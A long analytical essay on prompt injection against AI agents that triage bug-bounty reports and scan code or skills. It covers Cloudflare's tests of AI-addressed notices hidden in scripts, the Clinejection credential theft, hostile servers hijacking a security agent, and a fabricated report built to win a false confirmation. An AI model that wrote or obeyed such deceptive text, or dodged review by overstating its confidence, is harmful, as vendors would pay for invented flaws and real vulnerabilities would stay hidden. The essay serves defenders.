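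*When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) explains that repetition favours the attacker because projects often publish their AI reviewer's configuration. An attacker can test attacks repeatedly against that configuration before submitting one, and the project's own reviewer then has only one chance to detect it.

An attacker with a private copy of the reviewer can test many versions of a text, so even a small chance of success per version adds up. If each version has an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An experiment that tries a fixed text once would record a 5% effect, which might well be reported as non-significant. That result would be correct for a single attempt but would understate this attacker's chance of success.

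Keeping an agent's configuration secret makes it harder for attackers to practice against it, though they can still guess which model a company uses. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the agent, as they can with an open-source tool such as VulnHunter, whose instructions are public.

### Text addressed to scanners

Attackers have used such text outside experiments. In March 2026, Cloudflare's researchers noticed a surge in scripts for disguising internet traffic while examining Workers, small programs that customers run on its network. One script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices in several languages, all addressed to AI reviewers. Although these scripts were hosted on Cloudflare and didn't come from a public package registry, their writers had the same motive as someone who writes a malicious package, and the same control over what the scanner would read.

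The researchers then added similar notices to 100 scripts they already knew were malicious or abusive. They asked seven models to classify the scripts, in 18,400 calls. The report doesn't name the models but groups them as cheaper or flagship.

A few notices cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Small numbers of notices had little effect on one flagship model, but a thousand raised its detection rate from 67% to 76%. When notices made up more than a quarter of a file, the average detection rate reached 99%, because the models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud.

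In Cloudflare's tests, detection averaged 53% for files in which the notices made up only a tiny share of the text, compared with 67% for scripts with no notices. This difference probably exaggerates the effect of the notices, because they make up a tiny share mainly in large files, and the models did badly on large files anyway. Detection was close to 100% for scripts under 500 kilobytes and 12% to 18% for those over 3 megabytes, whatever the comments said. An operator would probably gain more from treating oversized files as unreviewed than from removing the notices.

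The 99% figure has a different weakness, because all 100 scripts were harmful. The test therefore cannot show whether the models recognised the harmful code or would have flagged any script with that many notices. One model also flagged 14 percentage points more scripts when the notices were in Russian. If it reacts the same way to Russian comments in harmless scripts, Russian-speaking developers will face more false alarms, and someone could cause them deliberately.

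With a thousand notices, some flagship models returned garbled text or refusals. If the program that reads the answer blocks a script only when the answer is "malicious", a garbled answer lets the script through. It is safer to treat a script with a missing or unreadable verdict as unreviewed.

Skills raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of one campaign that placed 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public registry. The instructions in malicious skills usually target the agent that will use the skill, but a scanner that uses a language model reads them first.

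Scanner developers have good reason to use a model anyway. Mecca and colleagues report that scanners based on fixed rules found only 21% to 35% of the prompt-injection and agent-control attacks in the MalSkillBench test collection, while model-based detectors found up to 98%. Their own scanner found all 345 modifications in their controlled tests. However, their threat model assumes an attacker who wants to influence the agent that uses the skill, rather than the scanner.

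Gandhi and colleagues' evaluation of their scanner, published in October 2026, also does not test whether a skill's text can mislead the scanner's own model. The scanner combines fixed rules with an optional review by a model, then validates each candidate finding against the source. On 5,520 labelled skills, 97% of the skills it flagged were real positives, and it found 95% of all positives. Besides accuracy, the evaluation covers interactions between skills, the contribution of each component and the quality of the suggested repairs.

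When Gandhi and colleagues tested combinations of skills, validation reduced the false-positive rate from 7.0% to 2.4%, but it also reduced the share of risky combinations found from 99.2% to 95.4%. The scanner therefore found and then discarded about ten of the 267 risky combinations. A malicious author would want validation to discard their combination too, but it is not known whether carefully chosen text makes that more likely.

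### One false finding, three checkers

Suppose a reporter claims that the print shop's template-download page returns any file on the server, when it actually returns only files from its own folder. The report includes invented output that looks like a private configuration file, and says that the shop's latest release accidentally removed the folder restriction. The report contains no instructions to the model, so an instruction filter lets it through.

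**One model reads the report.** The shop's documentation describes the restriction, but according to the report, the latest release removed it. The model can't check this because it has no running copy and no source code. A cautious model would request more evidence, but one that accepts the invented output would give a false confirmation, probably with a high severity.

**A second model reads the same report.** It assesses the report before seeing the first model's analysis, as at Elastic. Elastic counts this second review among its defences against prompt injection, and the review can help if an injected instruction works on one run and fails on the next. In this case, though, both models read the same invented output and the same false claim about the release.

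If each model wrongly confirms 30% of such reports, both will confirm between 90 and 300 of every 1,000, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated. A reporter who writes specifically for the model pushes the figure towards 300. Giving the second model the source code of the latest release would help much more than asking it to read the report again, because the code would show that the restriction is still there.

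The shop plants a canary, a secret string, outside the page's folder in a test copy. An agent sends the reported request to that copy, and code checks the response for the canary. The reporter could not have known the string, so the output invented for the report cannot produce a match. The page refuses the request, and the code finds no match.

The text cannot change that comparison, but it can influence the decisions around it:

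| Decision | How the report could still cause a false confirmation | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to run the test | It says that the flaw appears only under heavy real traffic, so the model accepts the flaw without a test | Record the finding as untested, never as confirmed |
| How to configure the copy | It asks for a setting that opens the whole disk to the page | Copy the settings from the real site |
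| Where to plant the canary | It describes a public folder as private | Let the shop choose the location |
| Which account to use | It tells the agent to log in as an administrator | Have the setup program fix the account |
| How to record the result | The model's summary repeats the reporter's claim despite the failed match | Have the comparison code write the verdict |
| What to do after a failure | It explains in advance why a test might fail | Ask for evidence of what stopped the attack |

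If an agent takes its configuration from the report, it can produce a genuine match that proves nothing. This is the same mistake as testing under unusual settings, except that the reporter chose the settings on purpose.

Someone who only wants to waste the shop's time succeeds even if every comparison is correct. At Elastic's prices, analysing and testing a report costs between $1.30 and $6.05, so 1,000 invented reports that reach the test would cost the shop between $1,300 and $6,050. If an engineer then spends five minutes on each, that adds about 83 hours of work.

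Text meant to get a real vulnerability dismissed has to take effect before the test. If the download page were vulnerable, it would still return the canary when tested, even if a comment in the code said the page was safe. The comment matters only if it leads an earlier model to skip the test. In Liu and Gao's experiment, false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate by 11 percentage points. If a reading model with the same weakness decided which of 100 real findings to test, it would wrongly dismiss about 11 more of them, and even a perfect comparison could not recover findings that were never tested. Testing a random tenth of the dismissed findings would catch about one of the 11. Over time that would reveal the problem, but most of the 11 would still be missed.

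A package scanner has even less protection, because it often has no specific attack to repeat. It can install the package on a test machine with a planted password and watch whether the package reads or sends it. If the package does either, reassuring comments make no difference. Otherwise, the package may be harmless, or it may be written to attack only when it runs somewhere else.

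## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

If the program around an agent lets it run commands, use credentials or post publicly, someone who deceives the agent can cause more harm than a wrong verdict.

This happened to Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. In December 2025 its maintainers added a Claude-based agent to sort issues filed on GitHub. Like a triage bot, the agent read text from strangers, though it didn't confirm vulnerabilities. According to Khan, in *Clinejection*, it had broad privileges, and anyone with a GitHub account could use it to reach the credentials used to publish Cline's releases. They could do this through a cache that the sorting job shared with the publishing jobs.

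Khan disclosed the weakness on 9 February 2026. Eight days later, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recounts that, for eight hours, every developer who updated the tool also received OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence of exposed user data, according to the AI Incident Database. The attacker's publishing token still worked after the disclosure, so an operator who switches off a deceived agent also needs to revoke every credential it could have reached.

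### A security agent meets a hostile server

Agents that test for vulnerabilities need to run commands, so deceiving one can do more harm than deceiving a bot that only sorts issues. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (August 2025) studied an agent built with the Cybersecurity AI framework (CAI), a set of open-source tools for making such agents. They had it test a server they controlled, whose pages contained text meant to make the agent run a command. In most variants of the attack, the command would have given the server's owner control of the machine the agent was running on. In one test, the agent sent its own settings, including an API key, to the server.

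Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each. Of the 140 attempts, 128 succeeded (91%), in an average of 20 seconds. The paper's headline figure of 100% is the share of variants that worked, and each worked at least seven times out of ten. The researchers call the systems in this test unprotected, but also say that every variant had worked while CAI's earlier safeguards were active. One of those safeguards marked the server's responses as data, and they speculate that this made the text look more trustworthy to the model.

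They then built four layers of defence:

- a container that isolates the agent's commands from the rest of the machine
- a filter on the pages the agent fetches
- a block on writing suspicious scripts to disk
- checks on the agent's input and output, partly by pattern matching and partly by an AI model

With these in place, none of 140 attempts succeeded.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI, so the company was testing its own product. The researchers also repeated attacks they already knew, and one filter searches for wording that appears in those attacks. Zero successes in 140 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% for the same attacks, and is little evidence of how the defences would handle new ones. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn that any new model capability could create a way round the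 defences.

They put false alarms below 0.1%. An agent that reads bounty reports would probably have more, because honest reports are full of commands.

### Newer models and attackers who adapt

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of CAI's four layers against an attacker who adapts to them. Researchers have run such tests on other agents, and the results are not reassuring.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tests seven models in 100 scenarios where an agent does an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker controls part of the last tool result and tries to get the agent to make one unrelated tool call, such as recording somebody's blood pressure. Sixteen attacking agents share notes and have up to 320 attempts per scenario. Against the strongest attacker, Google's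 Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of scenarios. The other six models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, resisted in 1% to 10%.

Argon resisted less often when the attacker was stronger. It resisted attacks by weaker Gemini models in all or nearly all scenarios for the first 150 attempts, but resisted attacks by a copy of itself in only 87% of scenarios. An operator who tests a defence with a weak attacker may overestimate how well it would resist a stronger one.

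Kurakin and colleagues ran their main test without the defences that Google normally puts around its models, so a finished product should do better. In a separate test with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 attempts at each. The main test used harmless goals for the attacks so that a model could not score well just by recognising harmful actions. This makes the results more relevant to triage, where closing a report or lowering its severity looks like routine work.

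Defences outside the model can hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. The attacker tried to extract secrets and revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check each answer before the user received it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Code can search for a known secret much as it searches for a canary, but it would have much more trouble recognising a false sentence in a triage summary.

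An attack can also fail because the attacker was badly equipped. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, describes an automated attacker that in most configurations never got the first success it needed to learn from. The paper does not count this in the defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

None of these three studies concerns agents that confirm vulnerabilities. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Dev T Y and Nath, 2026), a survey of agents that attack systems with the owner's permission, gives a reason to expect worse results from agents that confirm vulnerabilities. Existing guardrails were designed for systems that a person supervises, that receive trustworthy input and that produce only text. A testing agent works through many steps alone, reads what its target returns and turns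 its output into commands. Its operator should therefore assume that somebody will eventually deceive it, and should limit what it can do when deceived.

### Elastic's containment, choice by choice

Elastic designed its triage system assuming that any single defence can fail. Besides manipulated verdicts, its threat model covers stolen credentials, escapes from the test container, malicious packages and cryptocurrency mining on its machines. Each of its main design choices limits only some of this harm.

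#### Separate machines for reading and running

One virtual machine reads the report and never runs code from it. If the analysis recommends a test, a second machine runs the researcher's steps. The second machine has no access to the archive of reports or the triage history, so a malicious script there can't read other researchers' unpublished findings.

A deception can still spread when the report is read on one machine and the test runs on another, because the agent on the first machine decides what the second one does. An agent deceived by the report can recommend a misleading test, or reject a real finding so that no test happens.

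#### The platform token outside the agent

Elastic keeps its HackerOne token in the orchestrator, the program that starts the machines and collects their results, so a deceived agent can't log in to HackerOne as Elastic. The agent still has the keys it needs for its own work, and anyone who stole one could run up a bill. The reading machine has a key for Anthropic's models, and the testing machine sometimes has one for Elastic's cloud service.

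Elastic's post is inconsistent about where the HackerOne token is held. Its explanation for using two machines mentions HackerOne credentials in the analysis environment, but its defence table and FAQ place the token in the orchestrator. Anyone who copies the design should inspect a running machine to see which credentials it holds.

Some agents need a credential, for instance to propose fixes to the code. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), published by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, recommends short-lived tokens that work only for the repository and branch under review. The attacker in the Cline case used a token eight days after stealing it, which would have been impossible if the token had expired after an hour.

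#### No direct external action

Elastic's agent writes its results to storage. The orchestrator reads them and posts them on the HackerOne report as an internal comment, which the researcher can't see. Even if an attacker fully controls the agent, it can't message the researcher or open a public issue.

A deceived agent can still put text in front of Elastic's engineers, because the orchestrator posts the agent's comment to the ticket before anyone has reviewed it. Any AI assistant that later summarises the ticket will read that text too. The orchestrator could reduce this risk by accepting only fixed fields, such as a verdict from a short list and the eight CVSS ratings, and by labelling any free text as the agent's.

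The restriction has to be in the agent's permissions, because a deceived agent may ignore its instructions. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced approvals for agents that manage issues. An agent can suggest closing an issue, and the suggestion waits for a person to approve it. GitHub warns that this is "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can make the change directly. Agents also rate their own confidence, and high-confidence changes can take effect without review, so a deceived agent could avoid review by claiming to be confident. According to GitHub's documentation, approvals don't cover pull requests or code changes.

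#### Filtered network access

Elastic cuts the test container off from the internet. It also gives its machines no public addresses and sends all their web traffic through one proxy, which makes it harder to send stolen data out, download malicious software or attack other companies from Elastic's machines.

The reading machine has to contact Google's storage service and Anthropic. A proxy that checks only the destination can't distinguish an upload of triage results from an upload of stolen data to someone else's account at the same service. To block the theft, the operator would have to restrict which accounts the machine can send data to, as well as which addresses.

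#### Machines that end after 30 minutes

Nothing stays on a machine after it shuts down, and each machine starts from an image that includes the agent's instructions, so an attacker who takes over one run can't alter the next. But half an hour is 90 times as long as the average successful attack on CAI took, so the shutdown does little against an attacker who only wants to copy a key.

During that half hour, the virtual machine is the main limit on what the agent can do. Elastic runs the agent under an ordinary account, but that account can manage containers, which on Linux usually amounts to administrator rights.

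Elastic also limits how many machines run at once. Someone who submits many slow reports can therefore delay honest ones.

The protection between runs will weaken if the system starts to learn from its results. Elastic wants to feed engineers' decisions back into its calibration data. HackerOne already uses analysts' decisions to refine its recommendations, according to Pearson and Russchen's *56% Faster Validation*. If a deceived agent persuades an engineer, the engineer's mistake becomes an example that the system uses when it assesses later reports.

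### Where HackerOne requires a person

HackerOne gives its agents more freedom than Elastic does. Bounties and scope changes need human oversight by default, but the agents' other actions depend on permissions. According to Singh and Prins, an agent works within the permissions granted to it or to the user who invoked it, receives only the data it needs for the task, and leaves a log of its decisions. If it uses the invoking user's permissions, an attacker who deceives it can do more when an administrator started it than when a junior analyst did.

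Users can also change an agent's defaults. HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust* says that the company's assistant won't send messages or modify data without approval, but also that users can enable automations. A vendor should therefore check which automations its staff have switched on.

HackerOne's documentation is inconsistent about whether its agent can close reports. *How Hai Triage Works* says the agent can close a report or ask for more information when it has enough confidence. *Agentic Signal Enrichment* says that a person must review and apply every recommendation, and that the system never closes duplicates automatically. The two pages may describe different parts of the service, but both apply to customers of HackerOne's triage, so a vendor should ask which rule covers its programme.

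HackerOne's agent also reproduces some attacks, including cross-site scripting. It first checks that the target is in scope and that the attack needs no login, then runs the attack from an isolated browser. Unlike Elastic's agent, which uses a private copy, it attacks the vendor's actual asset, and the isolated browser doesn't protect that asset. Because the attack needs no login, a malicious reporter could send the same requests directly, but the vendor may have configured its defences to trust traffic from HackerOne. Vendors can limit the damage by listing a test site as the target.

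### Does human approval make errors harmless?

Elastic argues that errors don't affect safety when a person decides, but this is true only of errors that the reviewer notices. The reviewer works from the agent's internal comment, which Elastic calls the primary triage record and from which it says an engineer can validate or override the whole assessment. If a report has deceived the agent, the reviewer is relying on the deceived agent's account.

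Suppose the print shop uses the same arrangement for the false report about its template-download page. The page refuses the request during the test, but the agent, misled by the report, writes that the attack worked. An engineer reads the summary and approves a bounty, so the shop pays for an invented flaw even though the agent never had permission to make payments.

A false dismissal can do more damage. If the false code comment about the shop's gateway deceives the agent, and the engineer closes the report because of the agent's summary, customers' invoices stay exposed, which is a safety failure even though a person made the decision.

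Elastic's argument also covers only part of the process, because its engineers can't correct a false dismissal by HackerOne's own AI screening unless they look beyond the pipeline.

Pearson and Russchen report that after five months in production, teams accepted HackerOne's recommendations 94% of the time. This could mean that the recommendations are good, or that reviewers rarely question them. At that rate, reviewers would change about 60 of every 1,000 recommendations. They could have caught every error if 50 of the 1,000 were wrong, but would have missed at least 40 if 100 were wrong. An operator could estimate how often reviewers catch errors by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject.

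### What the reviewer should see

The original report remains available. At Elastic, the comment is on the same HackerOne page as the report, so an engineer who doubts the summary can scroll up to read the original.

This works best when someone other than the reporter deceived the agent. In the invoice case, the report describes the flaw clearly but the summary dismisses it, so a careful engineer would notice the conflict and look for the gateway. In the download page case, the report matches the false summary because the reporter wrote it to support the same conclusion. Only the record of the test would show that the page refused the request.

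Having people check every report in full would also remove most of the time saved by using an agent. At Elastic's 30 to 60 minutes per report, checking 100 reports would take 50 to 100 hours. If 15 of those reports lead to a payment, checking only those takes 7.5 to 15 hours. It makes sense to spend that time before paying or publishing, and to check a random sample of the reports the agent dismissed.

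For these checks, the reviewer needs evidence that the agent could not have rewritten:

- **The report as the model received it**, with any invisible characters made visible.
- **The result of the test**, including the server's raw response and the verdict of the code that checked it.
- **A list of what the agent did**, recorded by the program that carried out its requests.
- **The exact action awaiting approval**, such as the amount of a bounty and who will receive it.

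The agent's summary should come last, so that it doesn't frame the rest, with a link from each claim to its source.

HackerOne's report page already has some of this. It shows screenshots from the attack, a log of the tools the agent used and the agent's reasons for each step. The reasons are weaker evidence than the screenshots and the log, because a deceived agent would base them on its false beliefs.

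For the last item on the list, AWS describes an agent that pauses before a sensitive step and returns the name of the function it would call and the values it would use. An application then shows these to the reviewer. In AWS's broader approval design, the approval application holds the credentials. It should carry out exactly what the reviewer approved, so that the agent can't change the amount or the recipient afterwards. Czarniak recommends a permanent log of the model version, the test results and the engineer who approved a change, which lets people trace a bad approval later.

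### Permissions for a confirming agent

An operator can decide on each permission separately. The limits below suit a vendor that tests its own product, but a platform that receives more reports may have to let its agents close more of them.

| Permission | What a deceived agent could do | Reasonable limit | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Copy unpublished reports or private code into its output | Give it one report and the relevant code; let a separate program search for duplicates | It can still misjudge the report or leak the code it was given |
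| Run | Take over the test machine, steal keys or attack other systems | Use a temporary machine with no internet access, no valuable credentials and a time limit | It can run a misleading test and waste computing time |
| Comment | Reveal confidential details or mislead the researcher | Allow internal comments in fixed fields; have a person send public replies | Engineers may believe a false comment |
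| Close | Hide a real vulnerability | Allow it only for spam and clear duplicates, with an easy way to reopen; have a person close the rest | Some valid reports stay closed because nobody objects |
| Pay | Reward an invented flaw | Give it no access to payments; have a person approve the amount and recipient | The person may trust false evidence |
| Publish | Reveal an unfixed flaw or release malicious software | Give it no publishing credentials and no storage shared with publishing jobs | A person may publish a false advisory |

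## Measuring whether the verdicts deserve trust

An operator who lets an agent close reports needs to know how many valid reports it will close. Companies usually publish accuracy instead, which is the share of all verdicts that are correct. An agent can be highly accurate and still close most of the valid reports, or accept reports that are mostly invalid.

### What 90% accuracy means

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are valid, a base rate of 5%, and a checker correctly judges 90% of the valid reports and 90% of the invalid ones.

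| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Invalid | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The checker accepts 45 of the 50 valid reports, so its recall, the share of valid reports that it accepts, is 90%. It accepts 140 reports in total, so its precision, the share of accepted reports that are valid, is only 32%. An engineer who works through the accepted reports will find that about two out of three are invalid, and the rejected reports include five real vulnerabilities. A program that rejected every report would be right 95% of the time but would miss all 50 valid ones.

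If *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of invalid reports that the checker wrongly accepts, precision is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The same checker therefore gets different results from different inboxes:

| Base rate | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports accepted | Precision | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 95% |
| 15% | 135 | 85 | 61% | 85% |
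| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 50% |

curl's confirmed share rose from under 5% in 2025 to about 15% in spring 2026. If curl had used this checker throughout, its precision would have nearly doubled without any change to the software.

Dolan-Gavitt gives a more extreme example, a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The odds may be similar for a scanner that raises thousands of candidates, whereas a person has at least handled a bounty report before it is checked.

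When valid reports are rare, precision depends mostly on how often the checker accepts invalid ones. In the inbox where 5% of reports are valid, raising recall from 90% to 99% would lift precision from 32% to 34%. Accepting 1% of invalid reports instead of 10%, with recall still at 90%, would lift precision to 83%.

A checker that gives each report a score lets the operator choose the threshold for confirming one. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025), which covers automated reports about Node.js packages, sets precision at 80% because developers generally prefer tools at least that precise. At that level, recall was 99.2% for a fine-tuned language model and 94.4% and 93.2% for two simpler methods. Reporting both precision and recall makes the comparison meaningful, but the 80% precision would hold only where a similar share of reports describe real vulnerabilities.

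The share of valid reports in test collections is often very different from that in real inboxes. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 reports that HackerOne had published, of which 86% were valid. GPT-5 judged a test portion of these with 82% accuracy, so accepting every report would have been more accurate. It recognised only 28% of the invalid reports, but its precision was still 88.5% because few reports were invalid. In an inbox where 5% of reports are valid, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%, hardly better than choosing reports at random.

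GPT-5 is no longer a current model. Its results also improved considerably when the researchers showed it similar past reports with the reasons for their rejection. It then recognised 86% of the invalid reports of information disclosure, up from 29%. At that rate, about 25% of the reports it confirmed would be valid in the same inbox, where 5% of all reports are valid. Some of the gain may come from past reports that nearly duplicate the new ones. In the paper's example, the system retrieved the report that the new one cited. Adding only the vendor's list of covered products made the model less accurate, so an operator should test each addition separately.

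### Elastic's 85%

Elastic says its system agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 past reports, but does not say how many of those reports were valid. If 20% were valid, a program that rejected every report would have agreed with the engineers on 80%.

Elastic gives more detail about a smaller sample of 300 reports. Over five rounds of tuning, accuracy on this sample rose from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. Elastic does not publish recall, but these four figures limit the range of possible values if each verdict is counted as either accept or reject.

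Start with a program that rejects everything. Each valid report it accepts instead adds one correct verdict, and each invalid report it accepts removes one. At a precision of 52%, the gains and losses almost cancel, so the untuned system's 75% must be close to the accuracy of rejecting everything. That means about a quarter of the sample was valid. If the number was 78, the final figures work out as follows:

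| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 57 | 21 | 78 |
| Invalid | 27 | 195 | 222 |

Recall would then be 73%, or anywhere from about 60% to 87% allowing for rounding in Elastic's percentages. The tuning clearly helped, since the first version was barely more accurate than rejecting every report. But the tuned version probably still rejected about 13% to 40% of the valid reports.

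This calculation fails if Elastic counted a mismatch between two kinds of rejection as an error. That is possible because its records distinguish accepted, rejected and informative reports, and its system can also ask for more information. Elastic could settle this by publishing the table.

The 84% is also probably too high, because Elastic wrote rules to fix the errors it found in those same 300 reports. The 85% may be too high for a similar reason, since Elastic tuned its rules against its full history of 3,317 reports and does not mention keeping the 764 separate. The usual remedy is to tune on older reports and test once on newer ones.

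The figures also cannot be applied directly to Elastic's inbox. Elastic stratified the sample, choosing set numbers of reports from different groups, so the sample's share of valid reports may not be typical. Suppose the system keeps its 73% recall and wrongly accepts about 12% of invalid reports, but only 10% of incoming reports are valid. Out of 1,000 reports, it would accept 73 valid and about 109 invalid ones. Agreement would rise to 86%, but precision would fall to 40%. A system that rejected every report would reach 90% agreement.

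A sample of 300 is also too small to show which types of vulnerability produce the most errors. If it covers 20 types equally, each has 15 reports, and a type with a 10% error rate has about a one in five chance of showing no errors. When Elastic moved to its full history, it found more false confirmations of injection flaws than it expected, and access control remained the hardest type.

Accuracy on severity ratings needs a similar breakdown. Feng and colleagues found that models' errors were "structured rather than random", which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. They also cite an earlier test in which GPT-5 got about 79% of individual CVSS ratings right. A CVSS score is calculated from eight ratings, so a model with that accuracy would get all eight right only about 15% of the time if its errors were independent.

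In a post published on 4 August 2026, Elastic said that performance on new reports is "the number that matters" and promised to publish detailed production figures once it had enough data. Four months later, Kakavas's author page on Elastic's site still listed no other article, and the 85% remains a result on old reports.

### Sending the hard cases to people

Elastic's agent and a person reached the same verdict on 85% of 764 reports and different verdicts on the other 15%. Elastic writes that the agent handles most of the volume at 85% agreement, while "the remaining 15%" go straight to people. But Elastic could identify that 15% only because a person had already decided all 764 reports. Nobody can tell which group a new report belongs to until a person has judged it.

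The operator can only choose which reports to send to people using a signal available beforehand, such as an objection from the second AI reviewer. Suppose the agent is wrong about 150 of 1,000 reports, and the reviewer also objects to 150, but the agent is wrong about only 60 of those. If people check every report with an objection, 90 of the 150 errors remain among the 850 reports they don't check, an error rate of 10.6%.

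Elastic's review found problems in roughly 15% of validation cases, but this is a different 15%. It includes cases with inflated severity scores, and Elastic has not said how many of the cases also had a wrong verdict. This matters less at Elastic, where an engineer decides every report, than it would for someone who copied the system and automated the remaining 85%.

Confidence thresholds are another way to choose in advance. Elastic uses one in a product for security alerts, which are signs of a possible attack on a company's network rather than reports from researchers. Automatic closing is off by default. If a customer turns it on, the product closes only alerts that the agent classifies as false positives with confidence above a chosen level. Elastic advises customers to compare the agent with their own analysts first.

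That comparison has to cover each level of confidence separately. If the agent is right about 99% of the verdicts it rates above 0.95, the threshold is useful. If it is right about 88% of those and 84% of the rest, its confidence barely separates right verdicts from wrong ones, and closing every report rated above 0.95 would be wrong about one time in eight.

### HackerOne's comparison with its analysts

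HackerOne makes a stronger claim than Elastic. Lee writes that HackerOne's agents match or beat its human analysts on the simpler verdicts, but he gives no accuracy figures for the agents or the analysts.

The result of such a comparison could depend on which reports are included. Suppose analysts see equal numbers of simple and difficult reports, and are right about 98% of the simple ones and 80% of the difficult ones, for an overall accuracy of 89%. An agent that handles only simple reports and gets 95% right would beat that overall figure, even though its error rate on simple reports is more than twice the analysts'. Lee's wording suggests that HackerOne compared agent and analyst verdicts on simple reports only, but outsiders cannot check this.

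It also matters how HackerOne decided which verdicts were right. If it treated an analyst's decision as correct by definition, an agent could match the analysts but never beat them. HackerOne must therefore have used some other standard for at least part of the comparison, perhaps a second review or the outcome after a dispute. An outsider would need to know:

- how many reports HackerOne compared, and how it chose them
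- who settled the right answer, and whether they had seen the agent's verdict
- how many valid reports the agents and the analysts each rejected, out of how many valid reports
- the error rate for each reason for closure, because a wrong "duplicate" may bury a new flaw
- how often researchers contested an automatic closure, and how often HackerOne reversed it

HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* gives a "positive recommendation accuracy" of 80% to 95% for duplicates, with people reviewing the recommendations. If this means the share of suggested duplicates that were correct, between 50 and 200 of every 1,000 suggestions were wrong. That error rate may be acceptable when a person makes the final decision, as in that article, but it would be high for closing reports automatically. The figure does not cover duplicates the agent missed, and it may not describe the agents HackerOne uses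 to close reports today.

HackenProof's claim that AI triages 70% of its submissions autonomously has even less behind it. Ng's article gives no error rate.

### Past decisions as an answer key

Elastic measured its system against its own analysts' decisions, which assumes that the analysts were right. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) rejects the assumption, often made by people who complain about triage, that it is hard to get wrong.

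Zheng and colleagues looked for inconsistency by finding 259 pairs of published reports with very similar text but different outcomes. In 155 pairs, the reporter with the higher reputation on HackerOne got the better outcome. In 66 pairs, the reporter with the lower reputation did, and in the other 38 the reputations were equal.

This shows that similar reports can get different verdicts, but it is weaker evidence of favouritism. HackerOne adds 7 points to a reporter's reputation for a resolved report and deducts 10 for spam, so a better outcome raises the reputation that the researchers later compared. The paired reports also went to different programmes. In one example, Palo Alto Software fixed a flaw that lets an attacker trick users into clicking hidden buttons, while Kubernetes closed a near-identical report because the affected site had nothing sensitive to click, and both decisions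 may have been right.

Wrong answers in the answer key can make an agent look better or worse than it is. Suppose an agent agrees with analysts' past decisions 85% of the time, and 5% of those decisions were wrong. If the agent was right on every report the analysts got wrong, its true accuracy is 90%. If it made the same mistakes they did, its true accuracy is 80%. An agent that learned from the analysts' decisions is quite likely to repeat their mistakes.

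Standards also change. An agent that applied curl's current threshold for low-severity flaws would disagree with some of the team's older verdicts, though each verdict could be correct under the policy in force when it was made.

The problem gets worse when the person who supplies the correct answer has already seen the agent's answer. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (Musquez, 2026) describes how Elastic's internal security team measures its alert agents' correctness by comparing each verdict with the analyst's reason for closing the case. The team raised correctness on this measure from 60% to 92% by giving the agents more context, including each rule's investigation guide and the reasons analysts gave for closing similar cases in the previous 30 days.

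When correctness was 60%, analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries, so the analysts' verdicts were largely independent of the agents'. Now they read the summary first, and a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" fills in the closing notes and closes the case. If the agent were right 80% of the time, whether or not analysts checked, and analysts accepted its verdict in 60% of cases without really checking, its measured correctness would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92%. The added context probably did improve the verdicts, but we can't tell from the published figure by how much.

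The team's agents also treat analysts' past verdicts as the truth when they judge new cases, so if an analyst approves an error, the agents can later use it as evidence. In Musquez's example, 48 of a rule's 50 alerts were false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" for that rule would be right 96% of the time but would miss both real attacks.

Elastic has since let AI close 12% of these cases by itself. According to the summary on Musquez's author page, a later post reports the agents' accuracy at each confidence level. That is the right comparison, but it would be more convincing if the analysts had reached their verdicts without seeing the agents' verdicts.

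### Changing the judge

An operator could avoid the cost of human review by having another model mark the agent's verdicts. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, March 2026) shows how much the marks would then depend on the choice of model. The study examined Garak, a scanner that looks for weaknesses in language models rather than in ordinary software. Garak sends attack prompts to a model, and an evaluator decides whether each response counts as a successful attack. The model's score is the share of attacks counted as successful.

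The researchers collected about 23,000 responses from three models, covering 25 categories of attack. They gave the same responses to Garak's own evaluators, most of which follow fixed rules such as searching for certain words, and to a judge based on the model Grok-4.1. Any difference in scores therefore came from the evaluators.

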